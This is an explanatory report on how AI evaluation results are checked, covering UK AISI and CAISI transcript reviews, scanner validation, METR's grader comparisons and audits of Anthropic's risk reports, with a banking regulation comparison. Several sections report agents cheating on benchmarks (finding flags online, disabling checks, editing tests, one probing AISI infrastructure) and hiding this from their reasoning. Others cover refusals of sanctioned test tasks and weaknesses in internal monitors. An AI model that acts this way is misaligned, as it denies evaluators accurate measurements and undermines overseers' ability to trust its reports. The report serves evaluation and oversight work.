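In October 2025 the team published a study of what agents had done in a set of hacking tests. UK AISI had given nine models 71 private capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent attacks or takes apart a computer system to find a hidden string of text, the flag. Each model attempted each task ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts. The models came out between February 2024 and May 2025. They are not named in the study, and their two developers are labeled A and B.

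The agents had a command line, Python, two tools for analysing compiled programs, and a tool for submitting the flag. They had unlimited guesses. An attempt ended when the agent found the flag, filled the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), or used 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

The scores looked normal. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024.

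The team then read some of the failed attempts at ten tasks by hand, looking for signs of bugs or poor setup. It used ordinary code to measure the length of every transcript and count the types of message and tool call. Finally, it searched for telltale phrases and had GPT-4.1 scan the messages in a subset of transcripts for statements such as refusals or requests for help.

The worst fault showed up in the transcript lengths. About 30% of the transcripts from model B4 ran to roughly 800 messages, and 95% of B4's messages in them were apologies and refusals. B4 usually entered these in the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The phrase search found refusals in 10% of the transcripts from B5, the same developer's newest model, and warnings about the developer's usage policy in 31%.

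How far refusals lower a score depends on where they fall, because the headline figure counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. Suppose a model succeeds in half the attempts that it makes in earnest. If it refuses 30% of attempts at random, its success rate per attempt falls to 35%, but its chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts is still

1 − 0.65¹⁰ = 98.7%,

compared with 99.9% without refusals. If it instead refuses all ten attempts at 30% of the tasks, it cannot score above 70%. B4 looks closer to the second case. On seven of ten unsolved tasks that the team examined closely, B4 hardly used the command line or Python at all.

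Other models had trouble with the scaffold. The team had told agents to call a tool on every turn, but B1, B2 and B3 did so in less than 75% of their messages. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a short summary of the study, reports rates below 50% for two agents. Whenever a model didn't call a tool, the scaffold prompted it to continue, and these reminders used up its limited context. The reasoning models from developer A barely used their reasoning mode, even though the team had set reasoning to "high".

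Several models gave up. In one farewell message, which began "My dearest friend, after much deep reflection and careful consideration", A1 wrote that it could not access the program files it needed. Such a message may mean that the model quits too easily or that the task is missing files. The pass rate is zero in both cases, so someone has to inspect the environment to find out which it was.

Refusing tasks and giving up early both make a model look less capable than it is. In a test for hacking skill, that is the dangerous kind of error, because a user who gets past the model's refusals can use abilities the test did not measure. The team concluded that B4 might have scored much higher, but it did not rerun the tests with the refusals removed, so the size of the error is unknown.

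The team also only spot-checked its GPT-4.1 scanner and used it on a small part of the data. Running ten scanners on 90 failed transcripts cost about £300. At that price, scanning all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £21,000, or somewhat less because successful attempts tend to be shorter. A government institute can afford that, but it's a lot to spend on checking one set of tests.

### CAISI's search of its old logs

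In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, searched the logs of agent evaluations that it had already run for other purposes. It was looking for undeserved passes, whereas AISI had mostly looked for failures that were not the model's fault.

CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it built the review system described in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Three language models review each transcript using a rubric that lists the known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what does and does not count. They are also given the original score and the intended solution. Each model cites the relevant messages and rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases where the average confidence was at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating.

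CAISI found the following cases.

| Benchmark | Tasks | How agents passed | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | GPT-5 three times, o3 once |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Read a newer version of the code | o3 twice |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Satisfied the tests without a general fix | o4-mini on five tasks |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | 15 | Caused the required effect without the intended exploit | Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o |

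In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to craft a request that would trap a server in an endless loop. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader accepted this. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that triggered an internal check in the software, but it disabled the check instead.

The effect on the scores depends on the size of the test. Five tasks out of 498 change the score by one percentage point, about as much as o4-mini's score might vary between runs. CVE-Bench has only 15 tasks, so each is worth almost seven points, and at least three of them had loopholes that several models used.

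Attempts to cheat were far more common than successes. All 14 models that CAISI checked on Cybench tried to guess a flag at least once, and none ever guessed right. Some agents edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but this didn't help because the grader restores the original tests before grading.

"Cheating" is a harsh word for some of this. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that CAISI had never told agents that they could not look up Cybench flags online or that they had to use the specified vulnerability on CVE-Bench. Agents also found one Cybench flag in a configuration file where someone had accidentally left it. These cases are instrument errors, whatever we conclude about the models, because the score no longer measured hacking skill.

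CAISI changed its internet settings and its instructions. It now runs coding tests fully offline. In cyber tests, agents can install software packages and visit a list of approved websites, because CAISI had seen them use the internet for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation.

The old CVE-Bench prompt restricted agents to the files and information they had received. Read strictly, this ruled out downloading the target's source code, which human security researchers often do. The new prompt allows it, but forbids looking up exploit code or detailed analyses of the vulnerability. It also states that causing the required effect by any other means counts as a failure. The clearer rules also led the reviewer models to raise fewer false alarms. CAISI was also working to adopt an updated CVE-Bench in which the benchmark's developers had closed several loopholes.

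The search also revealed a problem with comparing results across evaluators. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify a setting, so CAISI learned of the difference by reading transcripts the other evaluators had posted. A curator could have prevented the confusion by adding a sentence to the documentation saying whether to allow internet access.

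### How to validate a scanner

Both institutes relied on language models to read transcripts, so their findings are only as reliable as those models' readings. Staff from AISI, CAISI, METR and several other organisations have since written a guide to the practice, *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). The guide uses "scanner" for any automated method of finding a pattern in logs, from a phrase search to a language model with a rubric.

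The analyst first decides what the analysis is for, then gathers the logs into a database, removes incomplete runs, and reads a sample by hand. Useful transcripts to read include successes that took suspiciously few steps, attempts that nearly ran out of budget, and runs by models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Next, the analyst turns a broad question, such as why an agent failed, into signals that a scanner can detect. The analyst then builds the scanner, validates it, and uses the results.

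Dubois and colleagues demonstrate this on Cybench, where models had scored lower than expected. They read transcripts and found refusals. Searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found only some of them, because models refuse in many ways, so they wrote a scanner that uses a language model to sort transcripts into four categories, from an earnest attempt to a complete refusal.

To validate a scanner, the analyst runs it and picks transcripts from every category of its output, including those where it found nothing. People label these transcripts, ideally without seeing the scanner's answers or knowing what result the researcher hopes for. One careful person is enough for a plain fact, such as whether a tool call worked. Judgements about quality or tone need several people, and the analyst should report how often they agree. The analyst then compares the scanner's answers with the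 human labels. If the scanner's model changes, the analyst must validate the scanner again, since two models may apply the same rubric differently.

The comparison gives precision, the share of flags that are right, and recall, the share of real cases that the scanner flags. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Recall is harder to measure than precision. Suppose a scanner reads 1,000 transcripts and flags 50 as refusals. A reviewer checks all 50 and confirms 45, so precision is 90%. The reviewer also checks 95 of the other 950, one in ten, and finds two refusals that the scanner missed. The scanner has probably missed about 20 altogether, so recall is about 45/65, or 69%, and F1 is 0.78. An analyst who forgets to scale up the two misses will get a recall of 45/47, or 96%, and an F1 of 0.93.

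The refusal scanner scored an F1 of 0.998 on 400 labelled transcripts and put 99.0% of them in the correct category out of four. Those scores are almost perfect, but refusals are easy to detect. One researcher on the project supplied the labels. The team also used the mistakes on those transcripts to improve the scanner's definitions, then tested it on the same transcripts again. A scanner will usually do better on the examples its makers used to correct it than on new ones.

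CAISI's search did not meet the full standard. People confirmed the successful cases that the reviewer models flagged, which guards against false positives, but CAISI warned that the system might have missed others. Its counts are therefore best read as a minimum.

### AISI's monitor for cheating

AISI did more to estimate what it had missed when it studied cheating in July 2026. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists the study under the Red Team, so at least one AISI team besides Science of Evaluation does this kind of checking.

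UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal by going outside the task's scope or breaking an explicit rule. A language model monitored each attempt at AISI's hacking tests by reading the agent's reasoning and actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much cheating it missed by testing it on cases that people had already identified.

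The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports how often each model tried to cheat in 475 runs: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. With 475 independent runs, sampling error alone is about three percentage points either way for the highest rates. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but the order of the three GPT models could easily be due to chance.

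Agents searched the web for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, and probed the evaluation software for answers. One tried to get into AISI's infrastructure during a task the institute had misconfigured. The rates are for attempted cheating, so they do not measure how much any score was inflated.

AISI calls the rates lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. They are lower bounds only if the monitor missed more attempts than it wrongly flagged, and AISI does not give either error rate alongside the results. Still, the monitor is more useful than asking the models. When AISI asked the models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and they often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

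### METR's comparison of graders and people

Reading a transcript can reveal that an agent took a shortcut, but an honest solution that passes the tests may still be poor work. METR investigated this because two of its results seemed to conflict. It had estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon at about an hour, but in a separate trial, experienced programmers worked more slowly when they used AI. A team that runs many kinds of measurement can notice such a conflict, which the builder of a single test would probably miss.

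For METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large software projects, and its solutions passed the human programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged whether the project could use the code as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and none was usable. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its core function. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one.

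That was a small study of one model, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the code. METR fixed both problems in a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), which found the 24-point gap between SWE-bench Verified's grader and the projects' maintainers. Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, mixed with 47 written by people, without being told which were which.

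The human patches served as a check on the reviewers, since the projects had already accepted all of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the maintainers' 68% rate for human patches, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scored 50%. Without that adjustment, the gap would have been 34.9 points, and disagreements among the human reviewers would have counted as errors by the grader.

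How much of the gap is instrument error depends on what the benchmark's score is meant to measure. Maintainers rejected some patches because the patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, and passing those was a grader error whatever the score means. They rejected others for clumsy style, which the grader was right to ignore if the score means only that the patch fixes the reported bug. METR also points out that the agents had one try, while a human programmer can revise a patch after a reviewer's comments.

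METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked 31 such patches, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. With so few tasks, the true share with a valid patch could be as high as 19%. OpenAI's audit had found overly strict tests in 75 of the same benchmark's tasks, so some good patches probably failed.

### What reached publication first

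All these teams found their errors after the runs were complete. For a decision about a model's safety, that is soon enough only if nobody had yet relied on the score.

AISI reads transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations, which is a much stronger safeguard than an occasional search of old logs. To the best of its knowledge, no published result includes a successful cheat. But the only evidence for this is AISI's own statement, and AISI does not report how many inflated scores its reviewers stopped. The claim also covers only errors that make a model look stronger.

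B4's refusals had the opposite effect. AISI published evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, almost a year before the transcript study. Staff may have caught any refusals in those tests at the time. The study does not name the models, so outsiders cannot check whether B4's faulty results had already appeared in a report.

CAISI's findings leave the same gap. CAISI named the models and counted the cases, but did not separate its published scores from its unpublished ones or list corrected scores. The search improved CAISI's later tests, but it is unclear whether it corrected anything that a reader had already relied on.

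Measurement specialists also make mistakes in their own publications. METR's 2025 update first appeared with a graph that showed no uncertainty around its result of zero usable solutions. That cannot be right, since a model whose work is usable 10% of the time would still fail 15 times in a row about one time in five. METR replaced the graph the next day and recorded the error in a changelog. AISI's summary of its transcript study attributes the 10% refusal rate and the policy warnings to two different agents. The full study attributes both to B5 and reports a 30% refusal rate for B4, which the summary omits. Dubois and colleagues name GPT-5 as the scanner they validated, but then give the result for Sonnet 4. None of these errors changes a conclusion, but a second reader could have caught each of them.

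Checking before publication will become harder as evaluations grow, because reviewers' time cannot grow as fast. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines a research task in which an agent and its 79 sub-agents generated about 13 million tokens. AISI's Transect tool arranges such a run on a timeline and links every label to the original messages, so that a person can find the parts worth reading. Pilditch and colleagues warn that only a comparison with ground truth can prove AI judges right, even when several of them agree. The same warning applies to CAISI's three reviewers.

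Where rule-breaking is common, CAISI suggests another way to catch it before results are published. A language model checks every attempt for violations as part of the scoring, and any attempt it flags automatically fails. This avoids having to find and withdraw inflated scores later. But the checker is then part of the grader, so wrongly flagging an attempt that followed the rules lowers the tested model's score.

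## Checks by an internal auditor in the company

An internal auditor works outside the team under review and, unlike the people who run evaluations or help others run them, does not share responsibility for the scores.

The main argument for having an internal auditor is access. A company's case that a model is safe depends on much more than test scores, and the evidence is scattered among its staff. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of work on Anthropic's first full report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model with goals of its own takes actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. Most of the last several months went on gathering information, such as who would see if the model did something strange, whom they would tell, and how quickly anyone would respond. This required talking to hundreds of people. It also drew attention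 to a file-permissions issue that nobody had been tracking, although it mattered to the argument about two or three of the routes to catastrophe. An outsider with only the published report would have had little chance of noticing that issue.

An auditor also has a reason to question favorable results, such as a low score on a test of dangerous skills, which the company has little incentive to doubt. Bank regulators noticed that users of financial models were similarly reluctant to question favorable results, and they have spent longer than anyone in AI working out who should check them.

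### The banking model

Banks use mathematical models to decide who gets a loan, value investments and estimate how much they could lose. In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known to bankers as SR 11-7. It covers managing the risk that a model is wrong or that a bank misuses it. The guidance divides a model into three components: the inputs, the processing that turns them into estimates, and the reporting that turns the estimates into something a manager can use. Under the guidance, banks should check all three. An AI evaluation has similar components: the tasks and environment, the grader and statistical code, and the table in the system card.

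The regulators' guiding principle is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. Challengers have better incentives when they are separate from the developers and the bank rewards them for the quality of their criticism. They need enough technical skill to do the analysis and enough knowledge of the business to understand what the model is for. They also need explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate their findings, and a boss senior enough to get faults fixed.

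The people who validate, or check, a model should generally have no responsibility for building or using it and no stake in whether it passes. Developers can do some of the work, but an independent person must then review it critically and do further checks. A full validation includes an examination of the model's design, ongoing monitoring of the model in use, and a comparison of its outputs with actual outcomes. The monitoring also covers the computer code. Only approved people should be able to change the code, and the bank should log every change.

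The Federal Reserve and OCC explain why a bank can't rely on a model's users to check it. Users focus on whatever affects their own results or pay, and they are less likely to challenge an output that benefits them. They may even conclude that a model is low-risk because its results look favourable.

Comparing outputs with outcomes is the most powerful check that banks have. Suppose a bank estimates that it will lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in 100. Over 250 trading days, it should expect

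250 × 0.01 = 2.5

such losses. If it has ten, the estimate is almost certainly wrong, and the validator can prove it without understanding the model at all. AI companies can't check their estimates of catastrophic risk this way, because they have no past catastrophes to compare them with. They can create artificial cases instead. Anthropic, for example, has tested whether its audits would detect models trained to sabotage its work.

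On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and a third agency replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps effective challenge but gives banks much more freedom in how to organise it.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who should validate | Generally, people who neither build nor use the model and have no stake in the result | Experts with enough independence to stay objective; rigour matters more than organisational structure |
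| When | Before first use, with a review at least once a year | Generally before first use, then as often as the model requires |
| If validation finds a serious fault | The bank should not use the model, or only under very tight constraints | The bank considers whether to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model |
| If a bank ignores the guidance | Examiners could treat it as a breach | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

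The law firm Davis Polk writes that examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as legally binding. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or behave unsafely. The new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, though the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces plans to ask for information about how banks use them.

Anyone who cites banking as a precedent for AI companies should therefore say which version they mean. A company could follow the 2026 version with almost any reporting structure, as long as its reviewers were expert, objective and influential. Both versions set out good practice, and neither gives figures on how many errors validators catch.

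Banks also use the term "internal audit" differently, usually to mean a further layer of staff who check whether the validators are doing their job properly, without repeating the validation. Internal auditors at AI companies do work closer to that of a bank's validators.

### Anthropic's reviewers

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team fits the description fairly well. Two of its members, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote the internal review of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but not completely negligible. The internal review was published beside it, along with a review by METR.

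The team had the same information as the report's writers, including evidence the report left out. Anthropic also showed the team all the text it removed from the public version and asked for comments on the removals (Anthropic, 2025). According to Bowman, the team checked every fact and did its own analysis of many results. So its review covered the evidence as well as the conclusion.

The reviewers agreed with the conclusion but disagreed with some of the framing and doubted parts of the argument and evidence. Bowman and colleagues largely accepted the criticism from both reviews, but published without waiting for agreement. Working with the reviewers led them to revise their account of how a model could cause a catastrophe. It also supported changes in training meant to make models' written reasoning more honest and easier to monitor.

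This is good evidence that the team had some influence, but weaker evidence about instruments. Neither the summary by Bowman and colleagues nor Bowman's talk identifies a faulty test, grader or score that the team caught. A reviewer who checks every fact in a 60-page report probably corrects some numbers, but the public can't tell which ones or how much the corrections mattered.

The review also came late. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, stopped collecting evidence for the report on 20 August, and finished it on 26 October. A bank would normally expect validation before first use. The delay was excusable because the exercise was practice for a future requirement and no decision depended on it.

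The practice has continued. Anthropic gave the team, and its technical staff more broadly, the unredacted text of its reports on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. METR received a draft of the team's review of the Opus 4.6 report (METR, 2026) and, later, a draft of an internal review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report.

Anthropic's formal rules are less specific than its practice. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Company experts assess the risks and draft the report. The company then collects internal feedback on weaknesses in method, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report and the feedback and decide whether the assessment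 is adequate and what to do about the model. They then send everything, including the feedback, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.

The internal reviewers' remit is broad enough to cover instrument errors, which are clearly weaknesses in method. But the rules on procedure and governance don't mention the Stress-Testing team, specify who appoints the reviewers, or require them to be independent of the people who drafted the report. The reviewers also have no power to stop a release. A report needs approval from the board and the trust only if the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

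Anthropic also has two narrower checks. It regularly reviews how it is carrying out the policy, and about once a year it pays an outside party to check whether it followed the main procedures. The outside check covers only procedure, so a company could pass it with a broken grader as long as the right people received the report on time.

Anthropic has also begun to review models before its own staff use them widely. The blogger thezvi welcomes this in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 report, but notes that the early review is much shorter and consists mostly of discussions among the people most involved. Most or all of the test evidence also comes from earlier versions of the model, so the results may not hold for the version that staff are about to use.

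### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the job to a Safety Advisory Group of the company's own leaders from different departments. The group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. OpenAI's top leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on councils within Google DeepMind and Google. When a model reaches a threshold that signals possible danger, one or more of these councils reviews and approves the response plan.

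These are committees of senior people who judge evidence and plans that others have prepared. They have more influence than a team of researchers and can send back results they doubt. But they are unlikely to read grader code. If a grader wrongly fails a fifth of attempts, the committee sees an ordinary-looking percentage unless someone lower down has already noticed the fault. The Stress-Testing team's reanalysis of results is better suited to finding such errors, though the committees are better placed to get them fixed.

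### Faults that Anthropic disclosed

In October 2024, after the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic checked how well it had followed the policy. The results are in the policy's online version history (Anthropic, 2026). Some evaluations had left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Testing only single answers can greatly understate what a user could achieve with the model if the user can recognise a correct answer. A model that solves a task in 20% of its attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten. Anthropic judged the risk of a large underestimate to be low and began tracking such gaps systematically.

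The same review found that tests in one area were not explicitly designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic had instead relied on observation and rough predictions. This is more a failure of validity than a bug, and comparing the tests with the policy's text was enough to find it.

The August 2026 Risk Report describes a weakness in the system that monitors how Claude behaves inside the company. Language models read records of Claude's work and flag suspicious actions. A second stage removes likely false alarms, and researchers then read about 50 of the remaining records each week. According to thezvi, the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the true alarms.

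A company might still use such a filter because it lets researchers find more real problems with the same amount of reading. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first stage flags 9,250 harmless records and 20 real problems each week. Researchers who read 50 of these at random each week would find a real problem about once every nine weeks. If the filter leaves 50 harmless records and eight real problems, they would find about seven a week by reading the same number. The filter is worth having, even though it discards 12 of the 20 problems. But it would be a mistake to treat a week with no findings as evidence that nothing had happened. This matters because Anthropic's argument that the risk is low depends partly on what its monitors would notice.

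The monitors also read the models' written reasoning, and the report discloses that Anthropic had exposed such reasoning to grading during training. This grading can teach a model to write reasoning that looks harmless, which would make the monitors less sensitive even if their code stayed the same.

The most serious disclosure concerned cyber evaluations in which Claude models got into real third-party systems. According to thezvi, Anthropic found the problem only through a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it announced three incidents on 30 July 2026. To save time, it had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of them. Staff found the missing set in August while preparing files for METR, and it contained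 a fourth incident from January.

In this case, the check on the instrument was itself faulty, and the company noticed the gap because it had to prepare a complete set of files for METR. An internal auditor could have exposed it seven months earlier by asking for the same files.

Another disclosure in the August report involves a safeguard rather than an evaluation, but it shows how a company's records can fail to reveal a fault. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and their logging on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, roughly 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges with unfiltered models. An auditor who looked up the number of flagged conversations would have found none and might have taken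 that as good news, whereas typing in a question the filters were meant to block would have exposed the fault at once.

The public record does not show whether the Stress-Testing team, or any comparable reviewer at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, found any of these faults.

### Can an employee be independent?

An auditor who delays a release may anger colleagues and cost the company money, including money the auditor would share in. Anthropic requires its outside reviewers, and everyone above them in their organisation, to have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with anyone there. An internal reviewer falls far short of this standard, because the company pays them and their chain of managers ends with the chief executive who approves the report.

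Anthropic has some protections against pressure. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, so people other than the official reviewers can object. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. These measures help someone who has already found a problem, but they don't give anyone the time or the duty to look for one.

People usually defend internal auditors by saying that outsiders don't have enough access to replace them, which is partly true. Bowman says external review was tricky to set up, and it took several attempts to settle what METR should ask for and which files it should receive. When a METR staff member later tried to find ways around Anthropic's internal monitoring, they found several new weaknesses, but none as severe as those the company already knew about.

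But a company can give outsiders access too, and having access didn't prevent insiders from missing things. METR saw the passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the Opus 4.6 report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) then reported minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught, and warned that the assessment might be weaker than it looked because models can detect when they are being tested. The Stress-Testing team had reviewed the same report and may have raised the same points, but if so, Anthropic had not fixed the problem by the time METR looked.

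The 2011 banking guidance offers a sensible way to settle the argument. The Federal Reserve and the OCC treat independence as a means of getting honest criticism, and would judge it by what reviewers find and how managers respond. The best proof of influence is a record of cases in which a validation led a bank to change a model or stop using it for some purpose. Anthropic's board and trust could compile such a record for the company's evaluations, since they receive the internal feedback with every Risk Report. The public has seen one full internal review and a short account of what changed.

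## Checks by outside reviewers

Internal auditors draw their salary from the company whose tests they check. Outside reviewers with no stake in the company lose nothing by reporting that a test is broken, so readers have more reason to believe them when they say a test works. Outside reviewers can also compare the company's results with their own measurements.

Some outside reviewers have a stake in what they find. Datacurve, which publicised the copying on SWE-Bench Pro, had made the benchmark that Artificial Analysis then adopted in its place. A competitor has a strong motive to find faults but little motive to say when a fault is minor.

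A company can commission a review, showing an outsider private material and asking for a judgement. Someone can repeat the measurement independently, with the same test or a different one. Or the evaluator can publish its data and code so that anyone can look for mistakes. METR, for example, reviews Anthropic's risk reports, runs its own tests on Anthropic's models, and publishes data that outsiders regularly criticize in detail.

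### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report in October 2025, its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, and one section of its February 2026 Risk Report in May.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR explains that it read drafts with and without redactions and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. It also interviewed an Anthropic employee to verify many of the company's claims, according to *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report*. METR still had to take many answers on trust, and it warned that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review".

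METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6, rates each major claim on its reasoning, the clarity of its evidence, and whether METR agrees with it. METR found no "critical" problems, meaning ones that would change the main conclusion, but it found significant weaknesses in the reasoning, many linked to its doubts about tests that the model could recognise.

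METR's list of the private evidence it received does not include grader code or raw transcripts from Anthropic's tests. METR therefore learned of some instrument errors only because Anthropic mentioned them. One concerned SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that its SHADE-Arena experiments had "methodological issues", which METR does not specify, and that Opus 4.6 would probably score lower than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried about the report's other experiments.

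Anthropic had also used an AI system to scan its training environments for incentives to seek power. Anthropic told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. People at Anthropic did a basic check of the unscanned environments and found them no more worrying than the rest.

The clearest dispute about an instrument concerned the staff survey Anthropic used to judge that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. The survey asked 16 people whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. At first, three thought this was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

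In March, METR objected that survey respondents might feel pressured to change an answer when the company contacted them about it, but it accepted that all five had changed theirs. For the May review, Anthropic supplied the survey questions and details of the follow-ups. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows that one of the five had never directly answered the question; Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

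The answer options were a more serious problem than the miscount. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would have ticked that box, and Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result. METR also thought the wording might nudge staff towards reassuring answers. One table, for instance, was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

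METR could find these faults because it had the questionnaire. A grader's faults are usually in its code, so a reviewer who sees only a written description of the test is unlikely to notice them.

METR began this review on 6 March and sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March. Anthropic's report still contained the mistaken claim on 27 April, though METR expected the company to correct it. METR published its review on 8 May.

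METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research.

### Repeating the measurement

METR's tests let METR check Anthropic's conclusion without relying on Anthropic's survey. Repeating a measurement can also expose a weak setup, as it did with Meta's cyber tests.

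Such repeats are rarer than one might expect from the number of published scores. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, for example, takes its figures directly from METR's analysis, so matching numbers on the two sites come from a single measurement. Outsiders can't rerun the whole test because METR keeps most of its tasks private. Even METR typically needs at least one to two weeks per model, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

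A repeat may also be too imprecise to reveal a moderate error. In January 2026, METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which UK AISI developed. It ran five models on the same tasks with both. METR reports that the estimate for o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Much of the difference may be chance, although two models scored significantly higher with Vivaria.

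METR's published estimates contained an error of about 20%, which is easy to miss if two runs done in good faith can differ by a third. Anyone who had rerun the tests but used METR's analysis code would have reproduced the error.

### The penalty in METR's code

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It timed skilled people on many of its tasks, had models attempt the same tasks, and fitted to each model's results the curve

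p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where, as before, t is the task's length, h the 50% time horizon and β the steepness.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code chose the h and β that maximised

C × Σ w[S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)] − β².

The sum covers all the tasks. S is the share of attempts at a task that the model passed, and w is a weight that stops large families of similar tasks from dominating. The sum is highest when the predictions match the results as closely as the curve allows. The last term is the penalty, and C, which METR had set to 10, determines how much the results count relative to the penalty.

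A steep curve has a large β and therefore a large penalty, so the code produced a curve slightly flatter than the one that best fitted the results. METR now describes pulling the slope towards zero as "not well motivated".

A flatter curve affects strong and weak models differently. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so the results fix its curve mainly at lengths where it succeeds more than half the time. The 50% point lies further out, where the slope matters a lot. Rearranging the formula gives

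h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

As an invented example, suppose the results fix a model's success rate at two thirds on four-hour tasks. If β is 1, the horizon is 4 × 2 = 8 hours. If the penalty lowers β to 0.8, the horizon becomes 4 × 2^1.25, or about 9.5 hours, which is 19% longer even though the model has solved no extra tasks. The task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time falls from 2 hours to about 1 hour 41 minutes.

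A weak model's results fix the curve at task lengths where the model usually fails, which are longer than its 50% point. If the model passes a third of eight-minute tasks, the same change in β lowers its horizon from 4 minutes to about 3.4. The penalty therefore made progress from weak to strong models look slightly faster than it was.

METR fixed the code by raising C to 100,000, which leaves the penalty in place but makes it too small to matter.

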